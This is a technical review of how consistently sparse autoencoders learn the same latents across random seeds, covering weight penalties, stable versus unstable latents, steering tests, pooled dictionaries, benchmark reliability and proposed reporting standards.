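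Jedryszek and Crook did not test this explanation, which assumes that the runs used Adam, the usual choice for SAEs. If it is right, penalties well below $10^{-7}$ should have almost no effect, because the small constant that Adam adds to the divisor (normally $10^{-8}$) would then outweigh the gradient. Their sweep included penalties as low as $10^{-12}$, but they compared seeds only at zero and $10^{-4}$. AdamW would also be worth testing, because it applies the shrinkage separately from the scaled gradient, so a weak penalty would stay weak for inactive latents.

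The decoder vectors are consistent with the dead latents having stayed where they started. At $k = 40$, the average absolute cosine between decoder vectors fell from 0.043 to 0.036 across the whole dictionary, close to the 0.035 average for random directions in 512 dimensions. Among alive latents it barely changed, from 0.043 to 0.042, so the lower overall average doesn't show that the penalty made the working latents more distinct at this sparsity. At $k = 320$, the alive latents became more nearly perpendicular, with an average of 0.028 compared with 0.035.

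### A weak baseline

The unpenalized SAEs agreed unusually poorly, with an MMCS of at most 0.32. That isn't far above the null of 0.18, and other studies found much higher values without a weight penalty. Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on the same layer of the same model, also with tied initialization and unit-length decoder vectors. At $k = 64$, the mean similarity of each latent to its nearest neighbour in another run was 0.79.

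Lim and colleagues measured 64% of the dictionary as stable, or about 5,260 latents. Jedryszek and Crook's penalized SAE at $k = 40$ had only about 850 latents with a decoder similarity above 0.7. The shared data order in Lim and colleagues' runs may explain part of the difference. Their measure also lets several latents have the same partner, but that probably matters little, because they found almost no near-duplicate latents.

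A penalty that leaves 1,699 latents has therefore probably removed many that an SAE could learn consistently with a better training recipe. Jedryszek and Crook don't give the number of training tokens. If their runs were short, the penalty may have helped by concentrating limited training on fewer latents. Repeating the comparison with AuxK and a billion tokens would show whether the penalty still helps over a strong baseline.

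### Steering

Jedryszek and Crook also tested whether the surviving latents are better for steering, which means adding a latent's decoder vector to the model's activations to change the text it generates. They drew 300 alive latents from each SAE at $k = 40$, had a language model describe them, and steered with each described latent on three prompts. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the steered text was more closely related to the description than the unsteered text was.

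Steering succeeded in 57 of 900 trials (6.3%) without the penalty and in 72 of 555 (13.0%) with it. The second total is smaller because only 185 of the 300 penalized latents received a valid description, while all 300 unpenalized ones did. The doubled success rate applies only to latents that the language model could describe. If the other 115 penalized latents counted as failures, the penalized rate would be 72 out of 900, or 8.0%. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 6.3% and 8.0% about one time in six, even if the three trials for each latent were independent.

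The penalty makes a randomly chosen, describable latent more likely to steer successfully, but it leaves fewer latents to choose from. If the samples are representative, steering with every alive latent on one prompt would succeed about 1,040 times for the unpenalized SAE and about 136 times for the penalized one. Jedryszek and Crook acknowledge that losing so many latents makes the method unsuitable when an application needs broad coverage.

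### The missing control

Jedryszek and Crook interpret the L2 penalty mainly as a way of choosing the effective dictionary size, the number of latents that still activate. The remaining 1,699 latents are still more than three times the number of dimensions, and penalized SAEs often had some of the best combinations of scores on SAEBench. Since surplus latents can lower agreement, a smaller effective dictionary should look more consistent.

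A useful control would be an unpenalized SAE that has about 1,500 latents from the start. Jedryszek and Crook leave this comparison to future work but suspect that such an SAE would learn largely similar features. Paulo and Belrose's finding that narrower dictionaries share more latents is consistent with this. A fair comparison would set the width to 1,699 at $k = 40$, use the same data and three seeds, and report the number of shared latents as well as the percentage. If the small SAE also shares about 595 latents, the penalty's only benefit is that it sets the width automatically. If it shares clearly fewer, the penalty must also affect which latents survive, perhaps because training can select them from 16,384 random starting directions instead of 1,699.

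An easier check is to take the 1,699 most active latents from each unpenalized run and count how many the runs share. This needs no new training, because Jedryszek and Crook published their SAEs. It wouldn't reproduce the extra training that the surviving latents received, but it would show how much of the gain comes from removing rarely used latents.

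## What consistent and inconsistent latents do

A recipe that makes SAEs more consistent is an improvement only if the latents it keeps are at least as useful as the ones it loses. Under an L2 weight penalty, for example, the latents that a language model could describe were somewhat better for steering, but most of the latents in the dictionary died. Gerasimov and colleagues compared consistent and inconsistent latents directly by training 96 SAEs that differed only in their starting weights.

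### The chance that a latent reappears

For each latent $i$ in one run, Gerasimov and colleagues count how many of the other $N$ runs contain a latent with a similar decoder vector:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\bigl\{\, s : \max_j \cos(v_i, v_j^{(s)}) \ge 0.7 \,\bigr\}$$

Here $v_j^{(s)}$ is the decoder vector of latent $j$ in run $s$. Several latents may match the same latent, but one-to-one matching gave almost the same set of matched latents.

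The main experiment used TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, trained on a billion tokens of activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. Each latent was compared against 95 other runs, so the standard error of its estimated recurrence rate is at most 5 percentage points. A latent counts as stable if it has a match in at least 91 of those runs and as unstable if it has a match in at most 4. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

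The average was about 0.75, so typically three quarters of one run's latents have a close match in a second run. Paulo and Belrose's figure of 42% is lower partly because their rule also requires the encoder vectors to match, and it comes from a different model and a wider dictionary.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the measurement on three layers each of GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries of up to 65,536 latents. Between 32% and 68% of latents were stable, and between 0.5% and 47% were unstable. In GPT-2, unstable latents were less common in deeper layers, falling from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10 in the smallest dictionaries.

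### Which latents carry the signal

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much each group matters by removing random latents from the main SAEs and measuring how much of the activations' variance the remaining latents explained. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents fire less often. Going by average firing rates, the removed unstable latents fired about 1.6 times as often in total as the removed stable ones, but removing the unstable latents reduced explained variance far less.

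They then replaced GPT-2's activations with these incomplete reconstructions. The model's next-token predictions got much worse without the stable latents but only modestly worse without the unstable ones.

This result follows partly from how SAEs learn. If a latent overlaps little with the others, removing it raises the squared error by about the square of its strength each time it fires. Its average effect on the error is therefore about its firing frequency times its squared strength, and this product also affects how quickly training settles the latent's direction. Latents that matter more to the loss are therefore more likely to end up the same in every run. Stable latents also reach higher strengths, and the four-to-one ratio may not fully offset this. Matching the two groups on both frequency and strength would show whether stability predicts a latent's importance beyond what those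 two factors predict.

Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. A language model wrote explanations for the latents, and Gerasimov and colleagues counted words in the explanations that passed a quality check. "Substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. A typical unstable latent fires on words that begin with "Tor", and a typical stable one fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given 100 explanations labelled by whether the latent was stable, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of another 100 from their text alone.

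The quality check was weak, though. It required a language model to score above 0.7 when using the explanation to predict which texts activate the latent. As the paper describes the test, 12 of the 14 texts were chosen because they activate the latent, so a model that always answered yes would score about 0.86. Perfect scores are more informative, and they were about 4.5 times as common among stable latents.

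### One plane, different axes

An unstable latent may be one run's way of describing something that every run represents. For example, one run can describe a plane with axes pointing east and north, while another describes the same plane with axes pointing northeast and northwest.

Latents cannot have negative strengths, so an SAE needs at least three to cover a whole plane. Suppose run A has latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and run B has them at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each run can reconstruct any point in the plane exactly with at most two active latents. But every latent is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbour in the other run, which is a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none match at the 0.7 cutoff.

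To compare the subspaces themselves, let the columns of $X_B$ be the decoder vectors of run B's unstable latents, and let $P_A$ project onto the $r$ main directions of run A's. The share of run B's vectors that lies in run A's subspace is

$$\frac{\|P_A X_B\|_F^2}{\|X_B\|_F^2}$$

where the double bars with subscript $F$ denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the example with $r = 2$, this share is 1. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that one run's main directions captured nearly as much of another run's unstable latents as that run's own main directions did.

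The shared region has far more than two dimensions. The unstable latents' effective rank was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable latents. Substantial overlap is unavoidable at that size, because a random subspace of 480 dimensions would capture about 62% of any set of vectors. A simple classifier provides better evidence. It was trained to recognize one run's unstable latents from their decoder vectors, and it worked almost as well on another run, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of roughly 0.7. If a tenth of the latents were unstable, labelling every latent as unstable would score 0.18.

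Gerasimov and colleagues also built synthetic data in 32 dimensions, with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lie in one plane. SAEs found the ordinary features in nearly every run, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. This doesn't quite show that SAEs learn different axes for the plane in different runs, because a cosine similarity cutoff of 0.7 counts any direction within 46 degrees as a match. A single random latent in the plane would match a given direction 25% of the time, and a set of 20 would almost always include a match. Either very few latents were in the plane, or most of the latents for those features pointed partly out of it.

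The synthetic data also contained more information about the hidden features than the SAEs had used. For examples with one active unstable latent, Gerasimov and colleagues added the reconstruction error back to that latent's vector and clustered the results, which gave cluster centres much closer to the true directions. The method requires knowing how many hidden features there are, and it didn't improve reconstruction. Still, the closer match suggests that a different training method could recover some features that look ambiguous.

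*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) is a theoretical paper on when separately trained networks learn similar representations. It predicts that initialization and regularization determine whether runs agree on individual directions within a shared subspace, but have less effect on whether they find the subspace. Measuring both kinds of agreement before and after changing the initialization or regularization would test this.

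### GPT-2 with random weights

SAEs also find latents in untrained networks. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, keeping the architecture and SAE settings the same. Many latents still got high explanation scores, possibly because activations in an untrained network still depend on the input words. But the share of stable latents fell sharply over a wide range of cosine cutoffs, and most latents were unstable.

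This control shows that consistency can detect a failure that explanations miss. Frozen random decoders similarly produced latents that a language model could describe. The shared data order also probably doesn't explain most of the agreement on the trained model, because the SAEs on the random model presumably shared their data order too.

### Consistency and reconstruction

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared types of SAE on GPT-2, again with 16,384 latents. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels:

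| Type of SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The paper reports TopK's stable share at $k = 64$ as 52% in one table and 45% in another, both far below the ReLU SAE's 81%. TopK's unstable share at this $k$ also differs between the tables.

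Paulo and Belrose disagree with Song and colleagues about which type of SAE is more consistent, and the ReLU result supports Paulo and Belrose. The result uses only decoder vectors, so their encoder requirement can't be the whole reason for ReLU's lead on GPT-2. It also fits the idea that dead latents lowered the standard SAE's score in Song and colleagues' runs. A dead latent that stayed near its random start would count as unstable, so the SAEs behind the ReLU result must have had very few of them.

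The most consistent SAEs reconstruct worst, but greater consistency doesn't always mean worse reconstruction. JumpReLU matches the explained variance of TopK at $k = 80$ and has a larger share of stable latents, although it uses 13 more active latents. ReLU's L1 penalty also shrinks the strengths of active latents, which lowers explained variance even if their directions are good. Refitting the strengths with the dictionary held fixed would show how much of ReLU's lower explained variance comes from this shrinkage.

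Changing the reconstruction loss had a clearer drawback. Ordinary squared error gives little weight to directions in which the activations barely vary. Gerasimov and colleagues gave those directions more weight, which could make the SAE more consistent but substantially lowered explained variance.

### A dictionary pooled from several runs

Another way to get a consistent dictionary is to combine runs after training. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) showed that combining the reconstructions of several SAEs is equivalent to joining their dictionaries, so the combined dictionary grows with every run. Gerasimov and colleagues kept the size fixed. They considered the latents from all runs in turn and added each to a pool only if its cosine similarity with every latent already there was below 0.7. They then estimated how often each pooled latent reappeared across runs, initialized a new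 SAE with the 16,384 most frequent ones, and trained it for about 2 million tokens.

The pooled SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. An SAE built from the least frequent latents did worse than one trained from random weights for the same number of tokens. On SAEBench, the pooled SAE scored slightly higher than a standard TopK SAE on sparse probing (0.673 against 0.656) and automatic interpretation (0.850 against 0.818). It scored slightly lower on two tests of targeted edits (0.258 against 0.269 and 0.090 against 0.107).

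Four source SAEs were enough to fill most of the new dictionary with latents that recur, though this requires four full training runs for one dictionary. Further training moved some latents toward directions that recur less often, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction.

This method selects latents that recur across runs, so its high consistency is partly a result of that selection. A stronger test would build two pooled dictionaries from separate sets of runs and compare them after training.

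### Whether matched latents mean the same thing

Consistency is most useful if a label written for one run also applies to another. The 1-to-10 ratings that Song and colleagues collected for the explanations of matched latents, from two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, test this across the whole range of decoder similarity:

| Cosine similarity of the pair | Pairs in the range | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
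| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.71 |
| 0.11–0.19 | 311 | 2.19 |
| 0.19–0.34 | 975 | 3.27 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.12 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.28 |

The mean rating rises at every step, but each mean covers only 20 pairs, and most of the 20 in the top range were probably close matches. That range holds 83% of all pairs. Splitting it at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 would show whether labels still carry over in looser matches, and would take only a few dozen more ratings.

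The ratings also need an upper reference point, because two explanations of the same latent, generated from different example texts, would not always get a 10. If such pairs averaged 8.5, a rating of 8.28 would mean that labels carry over almost perfectly.

### Good latents that only one run finds

Paulo and Belrose found that latents shared by more runs had better explanations on average, but that a significant fraction of those unique to one run had good explanations too. They tested each explanation on 200 texts, half of which activated the latent, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score over all latents was 0.72.

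One unshared latent fired on definite articles and similar words in legal and formal writing, and its explanation scored 0.91. Its closest match in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.27 and fired on punctuation and short connecting words. Paulo and Belrose chose examples where the two latents' explanation scores were far apart, so the examples don't show how common such latents are. All three of their poorly matched examples involve legal text, which may mean that both runs cover legal writing but divide it differently among their latents. If so, discarding unshared latents would remove usable descriptions of something both runs represent.

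A good explanation alone doesn't show that an unshared latent is real, since latents from a random network can have one too. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) provides a more independent check by comparing latents from SAEs on Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures, with known annotations of the proteins.

They first asked a language model to pick the odd one out among five protein segments, four of which activated a given latent. Of 141 rarely active latents, 17 passed. Latents whose average similarity to their matches in two other runs was at least 0.5 passed 53% of the time, compared with 6.5% for the rest. Consistency therefore helped identify interpretable latents, but eight of the 17 that passed were below the 0.5 cutoff.

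Those eight included some of the most specific latents. One fired on 9 of the 23 copies of the HRD motif, a short sequence, in the data. It and four latents for zinc-binding sites all had similarities of 0.41 or less. The latents that recurred most often tended to detect a particular amino acid wherever it appeared. This is nearly the reverse of GPT-2, where the unstable latents were the ones that responded to surface forms.

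Jedryszek and Crook also checked whether the five inconsistent latents belonged to a subspace that recurred across runs. The average subspace score was 0.13, compared with 0.36 for amino-acid latents, so they found no sign of a recurring subspace. The training recipe may have contributed to the inconsistency. These SAEs had $k = 256$ active latents in 384 dimensions, and sparse codes can't be unique when $k$ is more than half the number of dimensions. A lower $k$ might make the zinc and HRD latents recur.

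A simpler measure, the share of a latent's activations that fall on its most common amino acid, ranked latents better than consistency did. Selecting latents with a share of at least 50% recovered 14 of the 17 interpretable latents from a single SAE. However, Jedryszek and Crook chose the measure after seeing results on the same latents, and the language model's judgments relied heavily on amino-acid identity.

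### What consistency can stand in for

A latent that recurs across many seeds is unlikely to be an accident of its starting weights, and if its decoder vectors match closely, its label will probably apply in other runs too. Consistency is therefore a good way to decide which latents to examine first. But it can't replace a test of what a latent does, because removing matched latents often had clearly different effects in Li's experiments. It also doesn't show that a latent represents one true feature, because different runs can learn the same blend of features.

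When a latent doesn't recur across seeds, that is weaker evidence against it than recurrence would be in its favor. The latent may be one way of dividing a shared subspace, or it may detect something real that other runs missed, as the HRD latent seems to. Broader findings can also be stable when individual latents don't recur. *PhysSAE* reports that its measure of where causal effects are concentrated was stable across separately trained physics networks, even though the latents varied between SAE seeds.

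## The case for reporting consistency as a standard metric

Papers on SAEs usually report how well the SAE reconstructs activations and how many latents it uses. Song and colleagues argue that these papers should also report consistency. In their 2025 preprint, they called it "an essential evaluation criterion and an active research priority." But in the reviewed version, published in 2026 at the computational linguistics conference ACL, they ask for a consistency score mainly from people who design SAE architectures, run benchmarks or train SAEs for others to reuse.

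They want researchers to publish PW-MCC or a similar score routinely, build shared benchmarks for consistency and study what determines it. The preprint adds that scores should ideally be broken down by how often latents fire, and that benchmarks could use synthetic data with known features and uneven frequencies. According to the ACL version, the breakdown matters because a good average can hide rare latents that differ from run to run.

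### Reasons to report it

A consistency score would help with replication. A second group that follows a published recipe with a new seed may not find the latent that the first group described. If it doesn't, it can't tell whether the original finding was wrong or its own dictionary divides the activations differently. A published score would show how often to expect a latent not to reappear under a new seed.

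Consistent dictionaries also save work, because researchers can reuse labels. If a label carries over whenever the cosine similarity is above 0.58, someone who retrained Song and colleagues' TopK SAE for Pythia-160M would need to write only about 2,700 new labels. With the 30% overlap that Paulo and Belrose measured on Llama, about 92,000 of 131,000 latents would need new labels. This comparison is rough because the two studies use different cutoffs.

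The preprint also makes an argument about private data that the ACL version omits from its list of reasons. Suppose a hospital trains an SAE on a model's activations for patient records and publishes only the dictionary and its labels. Outsiders can't check the labels against the records, but Song and colleagues argue that they can trust a latent more if it recurs across seeds, because it is less likely to be an accident of one run. However, all the runs use the same records, so they share any quirks of that sample, and outsiders still have to trust the reported score. Training each run on a different half of the records would be a stronger test.

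Finally, Song and colleagues argue that many methods already assume consistency without checking it. Feature stitching, which compares or combines latents from different SAEs, clearly does. They say the same of steering, removing latents, and erasing knowledge or bias from a model, but the argument is only partly right for these methods. If adding one vector makes a model more polite, that result holds whether or not another run finds the vector.

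A second seed matters more for claims about the whole dictionary, such as the claim that a model has no latent for deception. About 35% of the latents in one of Paulo and Belrose's runs had no counterpart in any of eight other runs, so one dictionary is weak evidence that a concept is absent.

Ghosh and colleagues found that two SAEs can reconstruct activations almost equally well while sharing very few latents, so the usual metrics can't replace a consistency score.

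### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's latents as a useful way to decompose activations, not as a complete and universal list of features. On this view, disagreement between seeds is not a defect. Song and colleagues note, in support of this view, that other researchers have found several incompatible mechanistic explanations for the same model behaviour. But they argue that high consistency is attainable, citing their PW-MCC of about 0.80, and that a decomposition is more useful when its parts are stable.

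The average cosine of 0.80 doesn't refute Paulo and Belrose, because the average can be that high even if a large minority of latents never recur. The second half of the reply is stronger, but if there is no single correct dictionary, readers have more reason to want to know how much of a given one depends on the seed.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, accepts both points. It advises researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition instead of the true features, and to report stability across seeds, the percentage of dead latents and the rate of duplicates alongside reconstruction loss. Stability is also one of the five dimensions it proposes for evaluating all interpretability methods.

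Another objection is that exploratory work doesn't need consistency and that insisting on it could discourage exploration. Song and colleagues agree that a single run is useful for a first look, but they want measured stability for stronger claims, such as those about causes or safety. They concede more in the ACL version than in the preprint, accepting that for a one-off study with an established architecture, longer training or a wider search over settings can be a better use of compute than a second seed. A study that skips the score should then list the omission as a limitation.

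The importance of consistency depends on how the latents are used. Someone who uses a latent to form a hypothesis and then tests the hypothesis on the model itself loses little if the latent never reappears under other seeds. But they would need to train with more seeds before publishing a catalogue of the model's features.

### Whether the practice will spread unaided

Some researchers expect the field to settle on more consistent methods without being urged to. Song and colleagues respond that papers still under-report instability and that shared metrics would speed up progress. Recent studies support both views, since several groups now check consistency, but in different ways.

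Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) needed consistent latents for their main argument in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They study language models trained to reason step by step. For each one, they train a very small SAE on activations averaged over the sentences of the model's reasoning, and treat each latent as a category of reasoning step. They use the categories to decide when to steer a model that lacks this training. If the categories changed with the seed, conclusions about what the model learned from training would be hard to interpret.

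The test used an SAE with 15 latents on one 7-billion-parameter model. Across five seeds (ten pairs of runs), 93.3% of matched latents had a cosine above 0.7, an average of 14 out of 15 per pair. The mean cosine was 0.886. This is far above chance, since random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have cosines near zero.

Venhoff and colleagues contrast their result with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found, but Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to match. Venhoff and colleagues report their test for only one of the nine reasoning models they study. The test also doesn't cover the steering vectors, which they trained separately. They trained three sets of these vectors per model and kept the set that did best on held-out problems.

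*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* applies Paulo and Belrose's encoder requirement, but mostly reports the share of alive latents that meet it. Its figure of roughly 35% is not comparable to the 93.3% from the reasoning study, though it may appear to be. Researchers have started to report consistency but have not settled on a common measure, which supports the call for a standard.

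### Stability at a higher level

Critics also say that circuits and broad concepts matter more than individual latents. Song and colleagues reply that a circuit is hard to validate if its latents change between runs. This may not always hold, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents in different runs lie in much the same subspace. A finding about the subspace could therefore hold across seeds even if no individual latent recurred.

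The way to find out is to measure stability at the level of the claim. Barez and colleagues define a score general enough for this. Let $F_1, \dots, F_K$ be whatever the method finds with each of $K$ seeds, such as dictionaries or circuits, and let Align be a suitable similarity between two of them. The score is

$$\frac{1}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \text{Align}(F_i, F_j)$$

If the similarity measure is PW-MCC, this score is the mean PW-MCC over all pairs of runs. The score would show whether a circuit recurs across runs if it used a measure of circuit overlap instead.

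*PhysSAE* studies 18 small networks that solve physics equations, with three SAEs of 512 latents for each network. Matched latents had a mean cosine of 0.33 to 0.37, depending on the equation, and only 1–2% exceeded 0.7. Yet the paper claims that causal effects were stably localized. Removing the latent that best tracks a physical quantity changes the network's solution mostly in one part of the domain, and the size of that part supposedly varied little.

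The evidence for this stability is weak. The text gives a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the table it cites shows values from 0.11 to 0.33, which may include variation between physical quantities as well as between seeds. The comparison is also between separately trained physics networks, and the described procedure analyses only the first SAE for each, so the comparison doesn't show that two SAEs on the same network would give the same localization. On four of the six equations, randomly chosen latents with similar activity had effects at least as concentrated as those of the selected latents, so localization may be a property of most latents in these SAEs.

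The low cosine is only slightly above chance, since random dictionaries of this size would score roughly 0.25 after one-to-one matching. A likely explanation is that the SAEs averaged 77 to 141 active latents in a 128-dimensional space, where sparse codes can be unique only up to 64 active latents. *PhysSAE* treats the disagreement as normal for wide dictionaries, but a stronger sparsity penalty might have reduced it. A random-dictionary score and a note on the sparsity level would have let readers see this.

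### What a high score can hide

The results on individual training choices suggest objections that Song and colleagues don't list. A consistency score can rise without the SAEs learning anything better, either because they share starting weights or because latents that match poorly die. Very small dictionaries also tend to score well, so ranking by consistency alone could put the 15-latent SAE for reasoning above every full-size SAE for a language model.

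A consistency benchmark would also give researchers a reason to use fewer active latents, because sparser SAEs were usually more consistent across seeds. But if $k$, the number of active latents, is too small, every run can learn the same blend of features, so optimizing for consistency could favour dictionaries that are incorrect in the same way across seeds.

Song and colleagues describe PW-MCC as a practical lower bound on GT-MCC, the agreement with the true features, because it behaved that way in their synthetic experiments. This makes sense when runs make unrelated errors, because two matching latents are then further from each other than from the true direction. But if both runs make the same error, the latents match perfectly and the bound fails. A low PW-MCC is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than a high PW-MCC is of correct features.

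Song and colleagues also warn in their ethics statement that rare latents, such as features for minority groups, languages with little training data or infrequent behaviours, may be less consistent, and that researchers could then overlook them. An overall score would barely change even if these latents were inconsistent. If the 127 rarest latents in their Pythia SAE matched only at chance level, PW-MCC for the whole dictionary would drop by less than 0.003. The breakdown by frequency makes such a failure visible, though it doesn't show which rare latents are worth keeping.

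*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends reporting several calibrated measures together and treating none as sufficient. Its tests against known features or practical tasks could expose runs that agree on the wrong features. But even together, these measures don't rule out agreement that comes from shared starting weights. Two runs with the same frozen decoder would have decoder similarity far above chance, and their activations might also agree, because the same decoder calls for similar codes. Ruling this out requires starting the runs from different weights.

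The practical tasks also have problems. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), audited the metrics in SAEBench and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, at least for evaluating SAEs. The most reliable metric was a version of sparse probing called sae-probes, but even it distinguished poorly between variants of the same architecture.

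One of his tests compared four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, with three seeds each, on 34 metrics. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports that the same variant scored best for every seed on nine metrics, two different variants scored best on sixteen, and a different variant scored best for each seed on the other nine. If the best variant were random on the 25 metrics without a unanimous winner, we would expect three different winners on 40% of them, or ten metrics, which is close to the nine observed.

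Barez and colleagues point out that a difference between two types of SAE means little if it is smaller than the difference between seeds, and that few published comparisons have rigorously checked whether it is. This strengthens the case for training several seeds, whatever one thinks of PW-MCC. A researcher who trains three seeds for a fair comparison can compute consistency from the same runs.

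### What to report

For a new SAE method or a public release, a useful report would cover three seeds and give:

- what the seed changes (starting weights, data order or both), and how far the decoder vectors moved from their different starting points;
- the PW-MCC of every pair of runs and the mean, next to the score for random dictionaries of the same size;
- the same score by firing frequency, with the number of latents in each band and the cutoff for dead latents;
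- the number and percentage of latents whose encoder and decoder vectors both match at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9;
- the correlation between matched latents' strengths on text that neither run trained on;
- the width, L0, explained variance and a sparse-probing score for each seed;
- the study's main finding, repeated with each seed's SAE.

Li's study is a good model for the first item. It lists the seeds for its five trained SAEs and five controls with random decoders, and uses separate seeds for the random draws in each measurement. This lets readers distinguish variation in training from variation in the test.

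Anyone who releases an SAE could also publish, for each latent, how many runs with other seeds contain a match. Two other runs are enough for a rough label. A latent that recurs in 95% of runs would have a match in both about 90% of the time, while one that recurs in 5% would do so about once in 400 cases. Users could then see, without training anything themselves, which latents depend on the seed.

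### What it costs

Song and colleagues found that two or three runs gave a stable estimate of the mean PW-MCC. Three are better because two give only one pair and so no indication of the error. How much this adds depends on which SAEs the researcher repeats:

| Project | SAEs with one seed | SAEs including repeats | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE, trained with three seeds | 1 | 3 | 200% |
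| Seven types at six settings, all with three seeds | 42 | 126 | 200% |
| The same search, with two more seeds for each type's chosen setting | 42 | 56 | 33% |
| One SAE for each of 26 layers, with two more seeds for three layers | 26 | 32 | 23% |

The second row matches the size of Song and colleagues' search on Pythia. With the approach in the third row, they would have answered most of the same questions in fewer than half the runs. That approach requires choosing each setting by a criterion other than PW-MCC, which also removes the incentive to pick a very small $k$.

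Training SAEs with several seeds can take less compute than training each one separately, because they can share the same activations and the language model then processes the text only once. For an SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, producing the activations takes about as much compute as training the SAE, by a rough count of operations, so three seeds would take about twice as much compute as one. However, all three SAEs would see the same data, probably in a similar order, which may make them agree more. Giving each SAE its own shuffled buffer of activations would reduce this effect.

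Reporting consistency takes little compute for small models. *PhysSAE* reports a total runtime of 1.2 hours on one graphics card for all its experiments, which include 54 SAEs.

Matching dictionaries of ordinary size takes little compute. Song and colleagues needed a few hours for 65,536 latents, so 16,384 should take minutes and 131,072 about a day. Exact matching is impractical for the 16 million latents of the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained, because the similarity table alone would fill about a petabyte. Comparing a random sample of 10,000 latents with the entire other dictionary would still estimate the mean nearest-neighbour similarity with a standard error of at most 0.005.

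A second run of an SAE that large may be too expensive. Lim and colleagues offer a partial substitute, a predictor that uses six statistics from a single run to estimate which latents are stable. At $k = 64$, it ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency alone. But fitting and checking the predictor requires labels from several seeds, and it ranks latents within a dictionary instead of measuring how consistent the dictionary is. If tests showed that it still works at the larger width, a developer could fit it on smaller SAEs for the same model and use it to flag latents in the large one that may be unstable.
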